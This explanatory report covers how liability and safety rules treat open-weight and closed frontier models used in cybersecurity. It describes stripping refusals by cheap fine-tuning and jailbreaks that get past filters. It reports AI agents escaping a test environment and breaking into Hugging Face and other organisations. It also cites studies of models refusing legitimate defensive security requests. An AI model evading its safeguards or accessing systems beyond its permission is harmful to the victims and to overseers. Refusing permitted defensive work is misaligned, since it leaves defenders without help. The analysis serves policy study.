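# Open-weight and closed frontier models under safety regulation: how liability rules affect which models are used for cybersecurity

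## What are open-weight and closed models, and how do security teams use them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them, such as 10^26 operations. Computer security teams use these models to find and repair software flaws, and attackers use them to look for the same flaws. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access. A few governments have begun to impose safety duties on large developers, and legislators have proposed making developers pay for harm that their models help cause. These rules affect open-weight and closed models differently, so they may change which models a hospital or bank can use to defend itself.

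### Weights, and who holds a copy

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights has the model, and making a copy costs next to nothing.

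An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Examples are Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a hosted service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and some attach licence conditions. The difference between open-weight and open-source models hardly matters for misuse, since anyone with the weights can run either kind.

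Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples so that it gets better at a narrow job or behaves differently. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but through their own service and on their own terms. Someone who has the weights can also self-host the model, or run it on hardware they own or control. Some companies instead use an open-weight model through a cloud provider, which means their data go to an outside company, much as they would with a closed model.

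The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists advantages of hosting an open-weight model privately. No data go back to the model's provider, the user pays only for computing, and the provider cannot change or retire the model. Keeping data in-house matters in security work, which often involves private source code, passwords or records of a break-in. The drawback is that the best open-weight models in AISI's tests only matched closed models from four to seven months earlier.

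### Safeguards, and which of them survive publication

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. It can also add filters, typically smaller AI systems called classifiers, which read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It can monitor accounts for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are, ban some of them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

Many of the safeguards on closed models sit outside the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for Claude Mythos.

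Filters can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and a developer has to choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which classifiers block some requests the company knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

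Publishing the weights changes what each safeguard can do:

| Safeguard | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Every copy keeps them, but users can remove them by fine-tuning |
| Request filters | The developer screens requests and answers | Users who run their own copy can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse across accounts | The developer cannot see private use |
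| Bans and identity checks | The developer decides who gets an account | A user needs no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops the service or restores an older version | Existing copies go on working |

Trained refusals are the only entry in the table that is built into the weights, and they are not very reliable. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make doing so tedious and expensive.

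Closed models are easier to withdraw than open-weight ones. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Websites can delete their copies of a bad model, which deters casual users, but the copies on other people's machines remain.

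Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is another safeguard that survives the release of a model's weights, because the model never learns the material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The method has worked best for biological hazards. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

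Closed models are not completely secure either. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the unusual prompts that get past safeguards. Weights can also be leaked or stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can notice a failure and respond to it.

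### What security teams do with a model

Finding vulnerabilities means searching software for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security specialists, to search V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

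Once a team knows about a flaw, it writes a patch, which is a correction to the code. To test the patch convincingly, the team tries the attack on an isolated copy of the system before and after patching. Fixing a flaw can therefore require an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

In an authorised penetration test, the owner of a network gives testers permission to break into it, usually within agreed limits. The testers get in, gain more privileges and move from machine to machine as an intruder would, then report what they reached.

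After an attack, analysts read the logs, where computers record logins, connections and commands, to learn how the intruder got in, what they took and whether anyone is still inside. Often they also have to take apart malicious software the intruder left behind. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes models helping analysts connect such signals and draft rules to detect the next attempt.

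A closed model's filters block some of these jobs and allow others. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four classes, from prohibited to benign. Log analysis, incident response, patch management and fixing known flaws are benign, so any block there is likely to be an error. Penetration testing is "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic expected to block it until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users. For vulnerability finding, the classifiers are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic expects to allow many requests to find easier flaws, though it still blocks a large fraction of requests in the same class.

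The requests a model blocks can change from one version to the next. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

### Why a defender can look like an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the harmless-sounding request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why defensive and malicious uses are hard to tell apart. A programmer at an online shop might type it the week before a launch to fix the checkout page, and a thief might type it with a stolen copy of the same code. The model receives the same words and code from both, and nothing in them shows who the user is, whether they have permission or what they will do with the answer.

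Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests when they have to guess the user's intent. They analysed 2,390 exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models refused no requests for log analysis, but they refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against intruders).

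The study is partly out of date because its three models are from 2024. Its software also counted vague or evasive advice as refusal, which raises the refusal rates, and its figures imply that only about one request in twenty contained the suspicious words. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a system that receives only the text.

Developers have responded by collecting the missing facts outside the conversation, through verified access, which gives vetted security workers a closed model with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply with identity documents. Penetration testing requires the middle tier, which is open only to organisations and limited to 75 users by default. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids,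 and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It tested its models on a set of advanced requests, including some for developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Red access, completed 95.0%. Trained refusals were therefore nearly the whole obstacle for this kind of work, and a user of an open-weight model can remove them without the developer's permission.

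### Liability after harm and duties before release

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm that a defective product causes. A safe harbour is protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as following an approved testing standard.

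Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. In a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution and that this failure led to the harm. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to show that the developer was careless, but it would still have to connect its loss to the model. A product liability case would depend on whether the model was defective, and perhaps on whether a file of numbers counts as a product. If a safe harbour existed and the developer had met its conditions, the claim could fail even if the damage was severe. The hospital might also sue a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that used the model but did not develop it.

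This kind of liability applies after someone has been harmed. The developer decides which precautions to take, knowing it may have to pay damages later. Pre-release duties instead require the developer to take specific steps, such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or securing the weights, and a regulator can penalise a failure even if nobody has been harmed. The two can overlap, for instance when a safe harbour protects developers from liability if they have carried out their duties.

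The economic case for safety regulation or liability rules is that developers now bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, as Bengio and colleagues argue about general-purpose AI as a whole. Open weights complicate this case because a developer facing claims can repair or withdraw a closed model to limit further damage, but not a model whose weights it has published. Strangers in several countries may also have altered an open-weight model before anyone misuses it, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should then be accountable.

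### From a legal rule to the security of a network

A liability or safety rule can affect a security team only indirectly. The rule changes a developer's costs through expected lawsuits, insurance or compliance. The developer responds by changing what it releases, how strict its safeguards are or what it charges. The security team then switches models or does without one, which makes the networks it protects easier or harder to break into.

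Any step in this chain can fail. The expected legal costs may be too small to change a developer's release decision, or the developer may simply pay them. Fear of legal costs may instead lead developers to give up lawful and useful releases, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A security team that loses access to one model may find another just as good. A rule that deprives defenders of a tool may also deprive attackers of it, so the net effect on security depends on which side needed it more.

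Stricter safeguards seem to affect defenders' work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models in the summer of 2026. Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research arm Talos, argued in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to attacks in progress. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 during an attack because of a refusal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). These sources don't show that a liability rule caused the stricter safeguards, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

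People disagree most about the last step. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions make everyone less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers watch for them. He wants strong cyber abilities widely available in monitored closed models, and more open releases. His argument depends on defenders adopting new models faster than attackers do. AISI puts more weight on the delay before open-weight models catch up. If defenders with access to the best closed models use that time, they can prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

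## Who pays under existing law when a model is used in a cyberattack?

Suppose an AI model helps criminals find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and write an exploit for it. The criminals encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. Doctors postpone operations for a week, and one patient suffers a stroke that timely treatment would have prevented. The hospital loses income and has to pay investigators and replace equipment.

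The criminals owe compensation for all of this, but victims of cyberattacks can seldom find them or make them pay. The hospital will instead look for a defendant it can find who has money, such as the model's developer. Under current US and EU law, the hospital would probably recover little, and it and its insurer would bear most of the loss. The injured patient has a better claim than the hospital does.

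Both claims depend partly on how the criminals got the model. They may have opened an account with a closed model's developer and disguised their requests to get past its filters. They may have downloaded published weights and themselves removed the refusals. Or they may have downloaded a copy that a third party had already fine-tuned to answer hacking requests.

### Duty and breach in American law

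A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award compensation. American tort law is mostly state law made by judges. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). The hospital would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

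People generally have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and this can include the risk of enabling someone else's crime. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard stored anthrax against theft and criminal use. But courts limit the duty for ordinary commerce. Car dealers don't have to check that their customers have driving licences, although some customers will drive dangerously. A judge would have to decide whether releasing a capable model is more like storing anthrax or selling cars. Ramakrishnan considers the extent of the duty unsettled, but says it is indefensible to claim that developers have none.

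A developer is not liable merely for releasing a useful model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's crypto wallet, and doubts that any court would make the developer pay. The hospital would need to show that the developer should have foreseen serious help with break-ins and failed to take reasonable precautions. Past incidents make foreseeability easier to show. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports a similar point about autonomous agents, whose break-ins become easier to call foreseeable as they grow more frequent.

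The hospital's case for breach depends on how the developer released the model. If the model was hosted, the hospital can ask whether the filters were reasonable, whether monitoring flagged the criminals' account and how quickly anyone acted. If the weights were public, the developer could take few precautions after release, so the argument is mostly about testing and the decision to publish. Courts can find that the decision to release something was itself negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

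The developer can argue that publishing the weights also helped other hospitals defend themselves. Negligence law allows a court to weigh such benefits, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it to strict liability. The developer's safety tests could help either side. They suggest that it took care, but a test in which the model broke into a network also suggests that it knew the risk. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them.

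If a third party fine-tuned the model, that person is the more natural defendant. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that gets a model's weights from the developer and carelessly fine-tunes them for medical diagnosis. The university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The example fits less well when weights are published to everyone, because the developer didn't choose who received them and knows that people routinely remove refusals. Still, the hospital would have to persuade a court that this difference matters, and the person who fine-tuned the copy may be anonymous and unable to pay damages.

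### Proving that the model caused the harm

The developer will argue that the criminals caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act like this an intervening cause, and it can defeat a claim. But under a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime usually doesn't defeat the claim if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If the developer was negligent because its model could help people hack hospitals, it can't easily escape liability by arguing that a criminal used the model to hack one.

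Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This would make little difference to the hospital, because the developer would blame human criminals rather than the model.

Evidence is the harder problem, because the hospital has to show that the criminals used this particular model and that reasonable care by the developer would have prevented the damage. The developer of a hosted model may have logs of the criminals' requests, but only the criminals have a record of what they did with downloaded weights. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that users can disable watermarks, the hidden patterns that identify a model's output.

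As Ramakrishnan points out, this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish weights, which is riskier than hosting the model but makes harm harder to trace. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a court is more likely to find a developer careless for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

Even if the police seize the criminals' computers and find the model, its developer can argue that the criminals would otherwise have used a different one. This argument is strong if several open-weight models of similar ability were available on the day of the attack. The developer of a closed model can also make it once open-weight models have caught up, which took four to seven months in AISI's tests. If the criminals used a fine-tuned copy, the hospital may also have to separate what the original developer contributed from what the fine-tuning added.

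Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred where a negligent act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident had happened. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient with cyberattack victims who have strong evidence that a developer was careless but unclear evidence of the model's role.

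This would not help a hospital that does not know which model the criminals used. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980. Women harmed by the drug DES could not identify its maker, so the court let them sue manufacturers according to market share. But the manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in how well they can hack and how carefully their developers tested them.

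### Financial loss and product status

A hospital that proved all of this might still recover very little. Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from injury or property damage. The ransom, the investigators' fees and most of the lost income could fall into this category. Ruined equipment is property damage, but encrypted records may not be. The patient's stroke is a physical injury, so this limit doesn't apply to the patient's claim. The patient could also sue the hospital for poor security, without having to identify an unknown defendant.

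Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial loss when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This is not current law, but it could help the hospital if the criminals' agent carried out the break-in itself.

Product liability might spare a plaintiff some of the work of proving carelessness, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The most important ruling for AI developers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after he talked to a chatbot. A federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product and let the case continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review that decision. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court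 decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not. None of these rulings concerned a criminal who used a model to attack a stranger. A US Senate bill would resolve whether product liability applies to AI by creating federal product liability for developers and some deployers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Even if models are products, product liability covers only those sold or distributed commercially. A paid hosted service most clearly meets this condition. Ramakrishnan thinks weights published without a commercial motive almost certainly don't meet it, while weights published to increase demand for the developer's other services arguably do. The plaintiff would also have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult if it did exactly what its user asked.

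Open licences protect developers less than they may appear to. Developers release many open-weight models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which provide the material "as is" and disclaim liability. This disclaimer can limit claims by people who accepted the licence, but it would not normally stop the hospital or the patient from suing, because neither of them accepted it. A hosted service's terms would not normally stop them either, because only the criminals agreed to those terms.

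### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Model weights published before then probably remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

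The new rules clearly cover commercial hosted models, but it is less clear whether they cover published weights. The Directive does not treat information, such as "the mere source code of software", as a product. A court might have to decide whether a file of weights is already software, or only information until someone adds the code that runs it.

There is also an exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository isn't commercial by itself, but charging for it is, and so is taking users' personal data in exchange, except to improve the software's security or compatibility. A university that shares a model for research would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers might not be, because supplying software for free can still be commercial. The exception is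 also meant for software with open source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models don't meet those conditions, so it may not cover them.

If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business is liable for defects in that software and the original developer is not.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can become its manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying the result or putting it into service commercially. Product safety rules determine which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create or increase a hazard. Removing a model's refusals increases the hazard, but if the original developer predicted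 the removal in its risk assessment, the person who did it might not count as a manufacturer.

Removing safeguards is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed them with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Gomes observes that such changes fall below the threshold for modified models in guidance on the EU's AI Act. The Directive's fallback test depends on risk, not cost, so a cheap change could still count as a substantial modification unless courts borrow the AI Act's threshold. A hobbyist who uploads the altered model for free would probably not be liable anyway, because the upload would not be a commercial activity.

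The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. This defence fails if software or a substantial modification within the developer's control caused the defect, and "control" includes authorising others to make the modification. Since an open licence expressly permits modification, a claimant could argue that the developer authorised any later modification. That reading would make publishing weights much riskier in Europe, but other readings are possible.

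The hospital's patient would probably struggle most to prove that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the Directive's examples are inattentive machine operators and children. A court may well decide that a model which followed criminals' instructions was not defective.

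The patient might have a stronger claim against the maker of the hospital's remote-access software. Under the Directive, a security vulnerability can be a defect, and a third party's exploitation of it does not reduce the maker's liability.

Claimants get some help with evidence. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. These rules are useful against the developer of a hosted model, which may have logs to disclose, but a developer that published its weights has no record of the attack. Licence disclaimers have no effect against an injured person.

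### How much of the hospital's loss the Directive covers

Only natural persons, not companies or institutions, have a right to compensation under the Directive. The table lists the losses from the attack and some that patients might suffer if the malware spread to their own devices. It assumes that the claimant has proved a defect and a causal link.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
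| A patient's stroke after delayed treatment | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| A patient's phone, ruined by the malware | Yes, unless the patient used it only for work |
| A patient's family photographs, erased | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| Leaked medical records | Not by itself; data protection law applies separately |
| The hospital's encrypted records | No, because they are professional data |
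| The hospital's ruined servers | No, because they are professional property |
| Income lost from postponed operations | No |
| The ransom and the investigators' fees | No |

None of the hospital's own losses are covered. The result would be the same for a bank or a factory, and nearly the same for a self-employed dentist, who could claim for a laptop used both at home and at work but not for the patient files on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand: they are liable for harm to people but not for financial losses. A health insurer that paid for the patient's treatment could take over the patient's claim, so a developer might still have to pay an institution.

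The hospital would have to rely on other national law, such as fault and contract rules, which the Directive leaves in place. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output led to the damage, so the proposal would have done little for a hospital attacked using a model whose weights could not be traced.

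The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, one of the Socialists, talked to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

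### When the security team runs the model itself

The hospital's own security team may also use a model, which makes the hospital the deployer. If its AI agent mistakes a medical device for an infected computer and disconnects it, and a patient is hurt, the patient can sue the hospital for negligence whether the team uses a hosted service or runs the model itself. But running the model itself makes the team responsible for more of the decisions that a court would examine, such as which safeguards to keep, which systems the agent may act on and what to record. The provider of a hosted service makes some of those decisions, keeps some of the evidence and is a second possible defendant, although its contract may limit what the hospital can recover from it.

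A team that hosts an open-weight model itself has usually accepted an open licence that disclaims the developer's liability. That disclaimer may well bind the team, though it would not bind an injured third party. A hospital that self-hosts, for example, probably has no claim against the developer if the model fails, but it avoids possible liability for a leak of patient data by an outside provider.

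Penetration testing involves a more serious risk, because a client's permission covers only the client's systems and an agent can stray into someone else's. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when an autonomous agent breaks in. The company might argue that it never intended the access.

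A pending case may provide part of the answer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The group points to OpenAI's decision to disable cyber safeguards for the test. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

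The case matters to security teams because they too switch off safeguards and set agents to work on networks. California's ban on blaming the AI covers anyone who "used" it, so it would apply to a hospital or a small testing firm as well as to OpenAI. But it removes only one defence, and a plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the claim. Rutherford (2026) argues in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* that existing law already exposes every organisation whose agents can reach outside networks. Anthropic, however, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

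In the EU, a team that runs a downloaded model unchanged does not become its manufacturer, but a team that removes the model's refusals for its own commercial work might. This is because a substantially modified product counts as new, and its first commercial use can count as putting it into service. A security company that sells a model to clients under its own brand is treated as the manufacturer even if it changed nothing. If the original developer is outside the EU, the company that first brings the model to the EU market can be liable as its importer. This liability covers only injuries and damage to private property and data, so for most corporate security work the larger risk is still a claim in negligence or contract.

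## How would proposed liability laws treat published weights?

Under existing law, victims of a cyberattack have a weak claim against a model's developer, especially if the criminals used published weights. Several American proposals, none of which is law, would change this. Some would make the developer pay even if it had been careful, while others would protect it from claims.

To compare the proposed laws, suppose a US company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Two years later, a gang downloads them and spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning, which removes the refusals and makes the model better at attacking industrial control systems. The gang uses it to shut down a large city's power utility for four days. A patient on a home ventilator dies, the attack ruins $700 million of property, and businesses lose income. Police find the model on the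 gang's computers, so nobody disputes which model the gang used.

### California's SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

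The bill also required a developer's testing to cover the risks from modified copies of its model, called derivatives, as well as from the original. The developer had to take reasonable care that people could trace harm caused by a derivative to that derivative, as far as possible. Someone who fine-tuned a model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The gang spent far less, so the original company would have remained the only developer with duties under the bill.

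But the clause on fine-tuned copies was badly drafted. On a literal reading, it covered copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the gang's copy. The legislature probably meant to include cheap fine-tuning, since the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the risk that someone would modify a model after training.

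The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This requirement covered only training and copies "controlled by a developer", so the company would not have had to switch off the gang's copy. The shutdown clause didn't ban open releases, although critics predicted that the bill as a whole would stop them.

Only California's Attorney General could have sued under the bill. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a maximum penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation that caused death, injury or property damage, and 30% for later violations. A company that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked a first penalty of up to $20 million, and the Attorney General could also have sought damages. A court deciding whether the developer had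 taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether it followed the protocol and how it compared with its competitors, so a careful developer would probably have owed nothing for the utility attack.

The final text of SB 1047 asked developers for a signed annual statement of what harms their model might cause and how likely their precautions were to fall short. Critics sometimes made the bill sound stricter. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it as requiring developers to certify that their models "posed no potential harm". Newsom's objections, according to the same paper, were that the language was imprecise and that the bill might stifle innovation without making AI much safer.

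### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, goes much further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislators to copy. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

The Act declares developing, training and releasing frontier models to be abnormally dangerous activities. Courts already impose strict liability for other such activities, such as blasting. Under section 5(b), a frontier developer is strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model".

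Under the bill, a frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. To count as a frontier model, a model must work across at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the threshold as applying to models, but the bill applies it to companies. A company that has trained one closed model above the threshold could therefore also be strictly liable for a smaller open-weight model, if that model is capable enough. A company that has never exceeded 10^26 operations in a training run would not be covered, even if it published a more capable model.

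Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. The infrastructure clause has no minimum loss, and the Act doesn't define "significant", so most cyberattack claims would rely on this clause. The utility attack falls far short of 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage, but it would still count if losing the utility had a debilitating effect on the state's economy, health or safety, as a four-day blackout in a large city probably would.

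Liability is joint and several along the "chain of development", so a victim can collect the full amount from any one developer in the chain. That developer can then ask the others to pay according to how much each contributed to the harm. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any developer that fine-tuned it in an important way and any that published its weights. Only frontier developers can be in the chain, and the gang is not one, so the company would have to pay the victims in full and could not use the Act to recover anything from the gang.

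The Act exempts almost everyone else, including deployers, companies that build a model into their products, websites that distribute weights, cloud providers, end users and accredited universities. They remain liable under other laws. The exemption doesn't apply to businesses under common management with a frontier developer in the chain, so a developer could not avoid liability by publishing weights through a subsidiary.

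Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm could sue, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap in critical infrastructure cases. Contracts could not waive these rights, so the "as is" disclaimer in an open licence would not protect the developer. The Act doesn't list which losses victims can recover, so businesses that lost only income during the blackout might still face the usual limits on compensation for purely financial loss.

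### Does the open-weight clause extend liability or narrow it?

Section 5(d) of the ARCH Act applies specifically to published weights. It makes a frontier developer strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The institute's summary presents the clause as an added responsibility, introducing it with the words "Open-weight releases carry responsibility".

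The bill's text doesn't clearly support that description. Section 5(b) covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, foreseeable or not, with no time limit, and the chain of development includes anyone who published the weights. If 5(d) replaces this rule for open-weight models, it narrows the developer's liability by excluding unforeseeable harm and harm after the fifth year. If 5(d) is an addition to 5(b), its limits have little effect, because a victim who falls outside them can rely on 5(b).

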